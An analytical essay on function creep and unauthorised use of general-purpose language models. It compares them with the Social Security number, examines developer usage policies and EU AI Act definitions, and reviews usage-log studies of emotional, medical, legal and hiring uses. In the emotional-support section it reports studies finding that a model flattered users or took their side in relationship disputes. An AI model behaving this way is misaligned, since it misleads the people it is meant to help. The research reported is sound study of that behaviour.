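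That uses the term much more loosely than Koops does. The example concerns what someone could do with CLIP, and involves no gradual change in how anyone used it. OpenAI had also foreseen facial recognition, since it had listed it as out of scope. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) repeated both the example and the equation of function creep with dual use.

Two papers from 2026 apply the term to ways of governing AI. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) warn that once regulators use written instructions to control one problem with a model, they may rely on instructions for other problems without evidence that they work. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) applies the term to a proposed power to trace the people behind AI agents, which might first be used for serious crime and then spread to civil disputes or routine surveillance. Neither paper applies the term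 to a general-purpose model that is gradually put to new uses, so the question of what such a model's original function was does not arise in either.

### What a general-purpose model could creep from

The Social Security number began with one function, while developers build general-purpose models for many. If a model has no particular function, it is hard to see how its use could depart from one.

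One answer is that the function belongs to each deployment, meaning each setting where someone uses the model. Dedyaev argues that an algorithmic system's purpose depends on the institutions that run it and is not a technical property of the system. On this view, the charity's assistant had a function even though the model inside it did not. There is often written evidence of such a function. Neumann and colleagues explain that companies building on a model can give it standing instructions that specialise it, for example as an assistant for a single field. Their review of 287 papers found mixed evidence on how reliably models follow these instructions, so they are better evidence of what a company wanted than of what its system does.

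The deployment answer works less well when someone opens a chat product without a particular purpose in mind. A person who asks about a rash on Monday and a tenancy agreement on Tuesday has not changed the product's function. An adopter can also evade the answer by describing the purpose so broadly that it covers any use. If the charity had bought the assistant for "office support", the manager could claim that ranking applicants was part of that purpose.

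The function could also be defined as the uses the developer has tested and permits. This gives everyone the same published baseline, as CLIP's model card did. But a developer may permit a use it has never tested, or test a use in order to forbid it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that developers may not anticipate every application, and that evidence from one configuration of a model may not settle important questions about another. Under this definition, a developer could turn a case of function creep into proper use by editing its policy, even though nothing would have changed for the people whose applications the charity was ranking.

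*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that no language model is "general purpose" in any meaningful way. It therefore rejects the premise of the remaining answer, which is that function creep does not apply to general-purpose models because a model sold for its breadth has no original function to depart from. A model will respond to almost any prompt, but judging whether the response is useful often takes considerable knowledge of the context. The paper's low opinion of models' output is out of date for the best of them, but its distinction between responding and responding usefully still holds. The charity cannot conclude that a model ranks applicants well just because it will rank them.

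The concept of function creep does not seem to apply to a model considered by itself. Once an organisation adopts the model for some purpose, that purpose is the better baseline for judging creep. What the developer tested and permits is useful mainly as evidence when the organisation never settled on a purpose. This makes the comparison with the SSN less direct. The number had one original function for the whole country, so its spread has a single history, whereas a model has a separate starting point in each deployment. A growing list of uses for models is therefore not by itself evidence of function creep.

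Function creep also differs from unauthorised use. If an employer buys a model specifically to rank applicants, against the developer's rules, the use is unauthorised but isn't function creep, because the employer's purpose hasn't changed. The charity's ranking could be function creep even if the developer allowed it.

### Systems built for reuse

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, the researcher Arif Kornweitz objects to the idea that function creep is a departure from how algorithmic systems normally work. He writes that such systems are "built to be repurposed". A company may install a system to control who enters its premises, then use it to record attendance, and later to check whether workers are wearing face masks. He argues that treating each of these changes as an exception hides both that adaptability is one of the system's main features and the question of who had the power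 to define its purpose in the first place. His argument seems to fit general-purpose models even better than the systems he discusses, because developers advertise the models' adaptability.

One reply is that Koops's definition does not require function creep to be rare. If it happens all the time, there are more changes to discuss. A new use is also not proper just because the system can easily do it. An employer may have bought the entry system because it was adaptable, but if it told its staff that the system was for opening doors, they can still object when the employer starts using it to time their breaks.

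The reply is weaker against another of his examples. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency, kept biometric data on people receiving aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would think they were supplying information to the United States. The agency said Palantir had no access to the personal data. No system's activity had changed, so the case does not meet Koops's definition, but the workers had good reason to fear for their safety.

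Kornweitz also thinks that repurposing can be useful. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues took a medical system that scored patients' health risks and tested it for racial bias, a use its makers had not intended. The system estimated patients' needs from what their care had cost. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.

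## When a use counts as unauthorised

Unlike function creep, unauthorised use depends on what the people with power over a use have decided. There are five possibilities:

- The maker designed the tool for that use.
- Someone with power over the use has expressly permitted it.
- Nobody with such power has mentioned it.
- A disclaimer discourages it, for instance by warning that nobody has tested the tool for it.
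- Someone with such power has forbidden it.

Only a forbidden use breaks a rule. People also call a use unauthorised when the maker never mentioned it or merely advised against it, which makes a tool's spread appear to involve more rule-breaking than it does.

Control over how something is used can belong to its maker, the law, its adopter or the person affected. A ladder maker can advise buyers against using a ladder as a bridge, but can't stop them after the sale. A safety law can forbid such bridges on building sites, an employer can forbid its staff to make them, and a neighbour can refuse to let one rest on his wall. Any of them may permit what another forbids, so it matters who has withheld permission. A firm that rents out ladders has more control than one that sells them, because it can put conditions in the contract and take the ladder back.

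### The legend on the Social Security card

The January 1946 version of the Social Security card added the legend "For Social Security Purposes Not For Identification", according to the Social Security Administration's *Version History*. The first cards, in 1936, had no such legend. Many people took these words for a ban. In September 1961, after the tax authority had decided to use the number, the Social Security Administration changed the first half to "For Social Security and Tax Purposes". It dropped "Not For Identification" in January 1972.

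The federal committee reported in 1973 that many people thought the law forbade other uses of the number. In *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, it wrote that "this is not the case and never has been". It explained that the legend on the card was meant to tell anyone who was shown the card that it did not, by itself, prove who was holding it. This was accurate because the Social Security Board had never asked applicants to prove who they were.

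The dates support the committee's reading. In 1943, three years before the legend appeared, President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in any new numbering system, and the agency could hardly have meant to forbid what he had required. The words "For Social Security Purposes" count against this reading because they sound like a limit, but the agency rewrote them as soon as the number had another official purpose. This suggests that they described the number's uses at the time and did not restrict later ones.

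Unlike "Not For Identification", a later legend reflected a legal limit. From May 1982 the agency printed "NOT VALID FOR EMPLOYMENT" on the cards of noncitizens who had received a number for reasons other than work. An employer who ignored this legend risked hiring someone without the right to work, while ignoring the earlier one risked only misidentifying someone.

### Who authorised the number's other uses

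The Board designed the number for wage records, and presidents, federal departments and Congress permitted most of its other official uses. The permission for some of those uses was weaker than it seemed. The 1973 committee mentioned a narrow reading of Roosevelt's order, under which it covered only financial accounts and not employment or medical records. If that reading is right, the order did not cover the veterans' hospitals that began using the number for patients in 1966. The hospitals did not need the order, however, because in the committee's view federal agencies were free to use the number in any way they wished. Private firms were in a similar position, since no general law either permitted or forbade shops or clubs to ask for the number.

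The disclaimer on the Social Security card applied only to accepting the card as proof of identity. Forbidden uses were rare, at least until the Privacy Act of 1974 limited when an agency could demand the number. The voter checks that began in 2025 may be forbidden, but the courts have not made a final decision.

The issuer had little power over any of this, as it had concluded by the late 1960s. Congress could have prohibited new uses but mostly added to them. The people with the numbers had the least say. According to the committee, organisations generally linked a person's records without that person's knowledge and without giving them any way to protest or correct the records.

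Most of the number's official expansion was therefore authorised, though not by the people who designed it, and most of its private expansion was in fields where the law did not restrict its use. There are very few examples of the number spreading despite a ban, so its history is better evidence that models will spread into unplanned uses than that they will spread into forbidden ones.

### Disclaimers on model cards

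The model card for CLIP, an image-matching model OpenAI released in 2021, is an early example of a disclaimer for an AI model. OpenAI put every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope for the time being. It advised against even a restricted image search unless the user had thoroughly tested the model on the categories involved. CLIP's accuracy varied with the list of categories a user gave it, so OpenAI considered untested use potentially harmful. It put surveillance and facial recognition out of scope regardless of how well the model performed.

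Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service seldom refer to them. A company that built CLIP into a product would have gone against OpenAI's advice, but it would have broken an agreement only if another document had forbidden the use. Klyman also cites Microsoft's language model Phi-2. Its model card put direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation out of scope, yet Microsoft released the model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use.

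Most of CLIP's disclaimer, like the legend on the Social Security card, concerned what nobody had checked. Such a warning can become out of date when someone does the checking, as when a hospital tests a model thoroughly on its own scans. A ban would still apply after any amount of testing.

### Three developers' rules on advice and decisions

A usage policy, unlike a model card, is usually part of the contract. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Eight of the 30 explicitly restricted medical advice, so the same medical question could breach one developer's policy and go unmentioned in another's. All 30 forbade content that violated the law, so an illegal use was never acceptable just because a policy didn't mention it.

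Three current policies show how developers treat sensitive civilian uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024 and is much shorter. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a review of model terms, calls Google's terms "broad, vague, and light touch".

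| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A qualified person must review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and the patient must know that AI produced it | Nobody may offer others a tool for tailored advice that requires a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | No separate rule on advice, but a ban on deceptive claims of expertise |
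| Legal advice | The same conditions apply to advice on a person's own case and to documents for that person to sign or file | The same rule as for medical advice | The same position as for medical advice |
| Psychological help | Assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition counts as medical; general wellness content is exempt | No separate rule; the licence rule applies if the help requires a licence | No separate rule |
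| High-stakes decisions | Qualified review and disclosure in areas such as credit, housing and employment; a ban in criminal justice | Human review of automated actions in areas such as credit, housing and employment | Human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm individual rights |

All three also forbid using their models to facilitate self-harm. The law can be stricter than the policies, particularly on psychological help. Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws restricting AI therapy, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*.

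The developer attaches conditions to most of these uses rather than banning them, so the field alone does not determine whether a use is forbidden. The housing charity, for example, drifted from tidying letters to ranking job applicants. Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summaries from its high-risk requirements, but not the ranking of candidates. To rank applicants, the charity would have to tell them about the AI and have a qualified person meaningfully review the ranking, with authority to change it. A manager who reads only the ten applications the assistant picked has hardly reviewed the rejection of the other 190, so the charity would have moved from an exempt use to a forbidden one within the same chat window.

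The same use might not have broken the rules a year earlier. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to cases where a model's output reached consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. A ranking that only the charity's own manager saw would probably have fallen outside that wording. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

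It is harder to say whether people who ask a chat product about their own health are making an unauthorised use of it. OpenAI's rule on licensed advice covers tools that people build or offer for "others", so it does not apply to someone asking about her own rash. Google has no rule against it either. Anthropic requires review before advice reaches "an individual who might rely on it", which seems to concern businesses and professionals who advise others. But Anthropic also applies its requirements to "anyone" who makes a high-risk recommendation with its products, and does not expressly exempt a person who consults the model alone.

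A few rules let the person affected authorise a use. Google and Anthropic forbid tracking people without their consent, and OpenAI forbids facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Job applicants and tenants have no such power over the use of a model to rank them. Anthropic requires the adopter to tell them about it, but OpenAI and Google do not require this in these policies.

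An outsider may also be unable to tell whether a particular use is forbidden, because the developer may have permitted it in writing. OpenAI can grant specific partners exceptions, Google may make exceptions for uses with substantial public benefit, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers. Klyman points out that developers' custom contracts with customers are not public.

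### How OpenAI's rules changed

Until 25 October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI's approval before launching an application built on its models, and until 9 November they had to register the application, according to the changelog of OpenAI's current policy. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later. The change from prior approval to a list of prohibitions meant that a use OpenAI had not thought of, which would previously have needed its agreement, was now allowed unless the list covered it.

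The February 2023 list in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed the information. It also prohibited using the models to tell someone that they had or did not have a certain health condition, or how to treat one, even if a qualified person reviewed the information. OpenAI ruled out "high risk government decision-making" altogether. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limitations.

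By October 2025, human involvement had become the test in all these fields. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred tailored advice that required a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. They also barred automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including medicine, migration and essential government services. A diagnosis forbidden in 2023 was now allowed if a doctor was involved. The policies no longer included a separate requirement to display a disclaimer.

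People on social media took the 2025 text to mean that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, called this "not true", and the company said ChatGPT's behaviour "remains unchanged", according to a Verge report quoted in *ChatGPT’s usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice*. Baker Donelson read the revision as an attempt to limit liability, since users could still ask for such advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in similar terms. As with the Social Security card, readers thought the text controlled more than it did. The rule limited what customers could do under their contract but did not make the product refuse to answer.

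The 2026 policy loosened one restriction and widened another. OpenAI replaced "provision of tailored advice" with "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice", so the rule now targets people who make or supply such tools. It also extended the review requirement from high-stakes "decisions" to "actions", including transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services. An AI agent that files a benefits form is now covered even if it makes no decision. OpenAI's own summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" but does not single out the new wording on advice.

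Because of these revisions, any claim that a use is unauthorised must specify a date. OpenAI's changes resemble the 1961 change to the wording on the Social Security card. In both cases the issuer altered its text and a use gained a status it had lacked. OpenAI's reasons are not clear from the revisions. It may have given way to what people were already doing, gained confidence in better models or corrected a rule that was too broad.

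### Intended purpose in EU law

EU law offers a different test, based on more than the developer's contract. The AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If the intended purpose includes a use that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider takes on extra duties, which have been postponed and are due to apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027.

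Article 3 of the Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". It requires no bad intent. If a company sells an app for checking moles and a worried parent uses it on a child's rash, that is misuse in the legal sense, and the company could easily have predicted it.

The two definitions work well for the mole app because the company can name one use and anticipate the likely mistakes, but they fit a general-purpose model badly. If the provider describes the purpose as helping with almost any task, almost nothing counts as misuse. A provider could instead exclude a long list of uses, but most of them would be foreseeable, because the model can plainly attempt them and many people have access to it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation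 Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, with examples that run from disinformation to nuclear weapons. The advice is sensible, but a developer following it would have no obvious point at which to stop adding to the list.

Developers' contracts give little help in determining what a model is for. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. Two people coded each service's terms, and a third step settled their disagreements. All six sets of terms contained prohibitions, but none explained what the service was designed or suitable for. The companies also disclaimed any assurance about quality, although Pandit and colleagues note that the industry advertises these services for specific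 tasks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. For example, if a developer's policy forbids screening job applicants but its advertisement shows a recruiter using the system to do so, a recruiter who did the same would be breaking the contract by using the system for what EU law treats as its intended purpose.

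Under the draft guidelines, a provider that stays silent about high-risk uses would take on responsibility for them, whereas the Social Security Administration bore no responsibility when adopters used the SSN in ways that no rule mentioned, which they were free to do. An adopter can also take on a provider's duties by using a system for a high-risk purpose when the system was not previously high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

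### Forbidden or merely unplanned

Much of what people call unauthorised AI use seems to be unplanned rather than forbidden, at least in ordinary civilian work. Developers publish lists of prohibited uses, so a parish council that uses a model to sort objections to a new car park is within those rules even if no developer imagined it. If the council's own staff rules forbid the tool, the use is unauthorised by the council rather than by the developer.

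Developers have stricter rules for medicine, law, psychological help and hiring, but these usually require a safeguard rather than ban the use. For example, a clinic may use a model to draft treatment advice, but a doctor must properly review the draft before the clinic sends it out. Anthropic's policy also requires the clinic to tell the patient that it used a model. Outright bans, such as Anthropic's ban on using models for decisions about arrest and sentencing, cover a much smaller part of civilian work.

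Nobody can calculate what percentage of uses is forbidden from the policies alone. In the sensitive fields, it depends mainly on how often adopters pass a model's output to patients, clients or applicants without the review they agreed to carry out.

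## Where language models are used beyond their developers' plans

Usage policies set out what developers permit, but developers of hosted models can learn what people do from their records of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of these records, and academic researchers have examined smaller public collections of conversations. These studies show a lot about how individuals use chat products, but little about how employers and public bodies use models.

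### What the usage logs count

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, tracked use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. An AI model sorted the messages by topic so that the researchers did not have to read them. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, describes the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as 1.5 million conversations. The table below gives the study's topic shares as quoted in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

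Anthropic has published two studies of personal conversations with Claude: *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It also tracks work and personal use in its Economic Index series and published a new edition in June 2026. All of these studies relied on automated classifiers.

| Study | Sample | Main shares | What it leaves out |
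|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.58 million ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to July 2025 | Practical guidance 28.8%, seeking information 24.4%, writing 23.9%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9% | Business accounts; people under 18 or not logged in |
| Anthropic on emotional support | About 4.5 million Claude conversations, published June 2025 | Emotional or psychological needs 2.9%; companionship and role-play under 0.5% | Business accounts; stories and other content creation; extreme use |
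| Anthropic on personal guidance | 1 million Claude conversations, March and April 2026 | Personal guidance about 6%; of that, health 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12%, personal finance 11% | Requests for general information; what people did afterwards |
| Anthropic's June report | Claude conversations sampled every day in spring 2026 | Personal use about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | Access that programmers buy through other companies' clouds |

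The 2.9 per cent in the 2025 study covers conversations that met an emotional need, while the 6 per cent in the 2026 study covers people asking what they should do, including about jobs and money. Because of this difference, the two figures do not show that personal use of Claude doubled in a year.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the ChatGPT record to September 2026. It covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". None of these figures include open-weight models, since someone who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 sends nothing to Moonshot. People may turn to such copies when a hosted model refuses their requests, so the logs could make AI use as a whole look more compliant than it is.

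Emotional use is also hard to classify. Another study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its classifiers against human labels. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal conversations scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The one that judged users' intent scored 0.55. Only about a third of the conversations it labelled as "expressing", meaning that the user was sharing views or feelings without asking for anything, belonged in that category. OpenAI and Anthropic use different classifiers, but a share as small as 1.9 per cent could still be far from the true figure.

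Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that a handful of companies hold most of the data and often analyse it to answer their own questions. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose what to ask. According to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts but never saw the conversations themselves.

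Some of the summaries described violations of Anthropic's usage policy. That is direct evidence of forbidden use, but it doesn't reliably show how common such use is. Claude wrote the summaries, and according to the appendix, they sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems.

### Drift, or variety from the start

Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53 per cent of ChatGPT use to more than 70 per cent over the period they studied. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages multiplied by 3.4 and non-work messages by 8. Personal use made up a larger share of people's messages the longer they stayed. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from within groups of people who had joined at the same time, so newcomers with different interests do not explain most of it.

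This is good evidence of drift, though use was already varied at the start of the comparison, when more than half of the messages were unrelated to work. The topics also changed. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that seeking information rose from 14 to 24 per cent of messages while writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent. OpenAI had ruled out neither use.

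OpenAI's more recent *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up. This figure is weaker evidence of broadening use than it sounds, because the company sorted messages into 53 categories and counted every category a person had ever used, so the count could not fall. Someone who asked for one recipe in January and then used ChatGPT only for spreadsheets would still appear to use it more broadly in June than at the start. The study also found that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day after six months, which suggests growing reliance.

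Use of Claude became slightly more concentrated before it became more varied. In November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of conversations in its chat product, which Anthropic described as a slight increase since its previous report. The share had fallen to 19 per cent in the February week sampled by Anthropic (2026), according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks*. Anthropic attributes the fall to an "adoption curve" in which later users bring a wider range of requests. Programmers moving from the chat product to Claude Code, Anthropic's separate coding tool, could also have lowered the share, since coding has long been Claude's largest use.

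*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) goes back further, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Writing made up 53.7 per cent of the Australian conversations in November 2023 and more than half in February and March 2024. The study found that conversational, reflective and personal topics had become more common by 2025, alongside practical ones. This finding agrees with OpenAI's results, but public collections lean towards casual use, as Anthropic points out, and the people contributing to them may have changed.

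The data therefore show a wide spread of uses from early on, followed by a drift towards personal ones. They do not show a drift from permitted to forbidden uses, because none of the topic categories corresponds to a rule. They also show little function creep in Koops's sense, which requires a change in what a particular system is for. The nearest example comes from Anthropic's 2025 study, which found that in longer exchanges, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that.

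### Two per cent of a billion

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. If 2 per cent of them used it for emotional support, that would be more than 20 million people. Even a rare use of a product can involve more people than many health services see.

The published shares, however, are mostly shares of messages or conversations, which don't show how many people are involved. Suppose a billion users each send 100 messages a month, and 2 per cent of all the messages are about personal troubles. Because everyone sends the same number, those 2 billion messages must come from at least 20 million people, even if those people wrote about nothing else. They could also come from all billion users, if each sent two.

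Rare harms add up in the same way. Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases where the AI's influence might have fundamentally compromised a person's judgment. Depending on the subject, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for this. At those rates, 20 million conversations would include 2,000 to 20,000 such cases.

### Emotional support and companionship

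A *Harvard Business Review* article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. It drew on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people probably write more about being comforted by a chatbot than about getting help with a cover letter. Such uses make up a low single-digit percentage of both companies' logs. But the logs come from general-purpose products, and Anthropic notes that usage may be very different on services built for companionship.

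Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", but people still talked to it about persistent loneliness, anxiety and existential dread. Some of the counselling conversations came from practitioners asking for help with clinical notes and assessment materials. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that conversations shifted at weekends from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

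The evidence of benefit is weak. The 2025 study compared the first three messages of a conversation with the last three and found that people's language usually became slightly more positive. But people tend to open with the problem, so some of that improvement would appear whatever Claude replied. The study also could not follow anyone beyond a single conversation. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, asked for large trials long enough to show "durable benefits".

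A model can make a quarrel worse by agreeing with a user when it has only that person's account. Anthropic's 2026 study found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed outright that a partner was in the wrong, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

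These studies largely do not cover more serious harms. The Independent describes most early accounts of ChatGPT use as anecdotal, including those of people who spiralled into "AI-induced psychosis". Anthropic deliberately excluded both the reinforcement of delusions and extreme patterns of use from its 2025 study, so the study's reassuring averages do not reflect either.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence of cause and effect, though on a slightly different question. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again. Some participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would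 normally have given to the AI.

But 84.4 per cent of the participants named productivity as their most frequent use. The experiment therefore suggests that ordinary, planned uses can make people lonelier, and doesn't show what happens to people who use a chatbot as a confidant. The statistical evidence for the immediate effect is also only moderate (p = 0.03).

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely associated with how they approached AI than with how much they used it. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. Just under 70 per cent said that life was going well or very well, a share similar to that of the general public. The study measured associations, so people whose lives are going well may simply use AI more deliberately.

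Anthropic began adapting Claude for emotional use while still describing it as not designed for that use. In 2025 it started working with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people in distress. By April 2026 it had turned the situations that produced sycophancy into training exercises. In tests on relationship conversations, its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as the one before. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the exercises, because many other things changed between the two models.

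### Medical and legal advice

OpenAI's 2023 policy ruled out diagnosis and treatment advice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that by January 2026 more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. According to OpenAI's summary of an event it held on the launch, an executive put the daily figure at over 40 million. These figures include people who wanted a workout plan, so they overstate the demand for medical advice. But Goldman's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on the day of the launch, noted that some users were already uploading blood test results and medical scans.

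OpenAI explicitly presented ChatGPT Health as a response to how people were already using ChatGPT. The product is a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect medical records and fitness apps, and where OpenAI stores health conversations apart from the rest. One advertised use is understanding recent test results. OpenAI also launched a service for health organisations, OpenAI for Healthcare.

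OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports clinicians' care without replacing it. A person who uploads a scan and asks what is wrong is still using it outside its stated purpose, even though it was built for health questions.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude "is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care", yet health and wellness was the most common subject on which people sought personal guidance from it. In a sample of about 639,000 conversations, after repeat users were removed, people sought personal guidance in 37,657. Health accounted for 27 per cent of those, or roughly 1.6 per cent of the whole sample. These figures exclude people who asked a general question about a disease without asking what to do.

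Some of these users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without a model's advice they may have none at all, which makes the comparison with a doctor less useful. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an American freelancer who credits Claude with leading to the right diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. This is one person's account, selected by the company, but it shows why people might continue a use that the developer advises against.

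The logs cannot show how often medical answers were wrong or what happened to the people who relied on them. The questions Anthropic cites about medication doses and infant care suggest that some mistakes would be dangerous. Anthropic also cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that people were very likely to follow an AI's guidance whether the stakes were low or high.

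There is much less evidence of people using language models for legal advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that users were turning to ChatGPT for legal help, but The Independent noted that he did not say how many. Anthropic's guidance study had a legal category, which was smaller than personal finance, at 11 per cent of guidance conversations. Legal guidance therefore made up less than about 0.7 per cent of all conversations in the sample. These included questions about ways to immigrate, where a bad answer could lead someone to lose the right to stay in a country.

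Demand for advice of this kind can also be seasonal. In its June report, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Some users presumably wanted a form explained and others wanted to know what they owed, but the published figure does not separate the two groups.

Lawyers also use models in their own work. An Israeli lawyer told Anthropic's interviewers that AI saved time in reviewing contracts, but worried about losing the ability to read them unaided. Unlike a tenant asking about an eviction, a lawyer is qualified to check the model's answer.

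### Decisions about other people

The evidence is weakest for decisions by employers and public bodies. The resemblance to the SSN would matter most there, because the people affected may not have chosen to have a language model used.

It is unclear from the usage logs whether public agencies were already using models to make high-stakes decisions before OpenAI replaced its 2023 ban with a requirement for human review. Employers and agencies often use business accounts or build a model into their own software, and the ChatGPT studies and Anthropic's outside pilot exclude that traffic.

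The available figures at best suggest that people use language models to make decisions about particular individuals. In the ChatGPT study, "making decisions and solving problems" was among the two most common work activities in every occupation with enough data to compare, but that category includes both choosing a supplier and rejecting an applicant. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half the conversations in the outside pilot involved people delegating consequential tasks. However, a consequential task, such as repairing a company's payment software, may not involve a decision about a particular person.

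Anthropic's June report contains mild evidence to the contrary. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents to a survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers may be using Claude mostly for tasks other than management, and many respondents said AI lacked judgment and management ability. However, managers who answer a developer's survey are not typical, and even a small part of the 4 per cent could include many hiring decisions.

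If a personnel officer at a charity used her own chat account to rank 200 applicants, the logs would record this as summarising documents, and her employer might not know about it. Michigan's MiDAS system shows how much harm badly automated decisions can do, but it was not a language model. The logs do not show whether language models have spread widely into such decisions in this field.

### Whether permission follows use

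Health is the clearest case of use preceding authorisation. Hundreds of millions of people asked health questions, and some supplied their test results, before OpenAI released a product for this purpose. However, OpenAI says that it had worked with more than 260 physicians over two years, collecting their comments on its models' answers, so it had been preparing for health questions since about the beginning of 2024, well before the release. That preparation may itself have been a response to demand.

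Emotional support only partly fits the precedent of the Social Security number. Anthropic studied this use and trained its model to handle it better, but kept saying that the product was not meant for it. OpenAI changed its wording on legal advice in November 2026, and the wording now leaves out people asking about their own cases. People were already asking such questions, but there is no evidence that this prompted the change.

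Romantic and sexual role-play is an exception to the pattern. Anthropic's policy prohibits sexually explicit content, and the company trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. In 2025 it found that fewer than one conversation in a thousand involved such role-play, and it credited the training. People who wanted a romantic companion could easily have gone to a service that offers one, so Anthropic may have displaced the use more than prevented it. Still, the company refused a use that people wanted and did not later adopt it.

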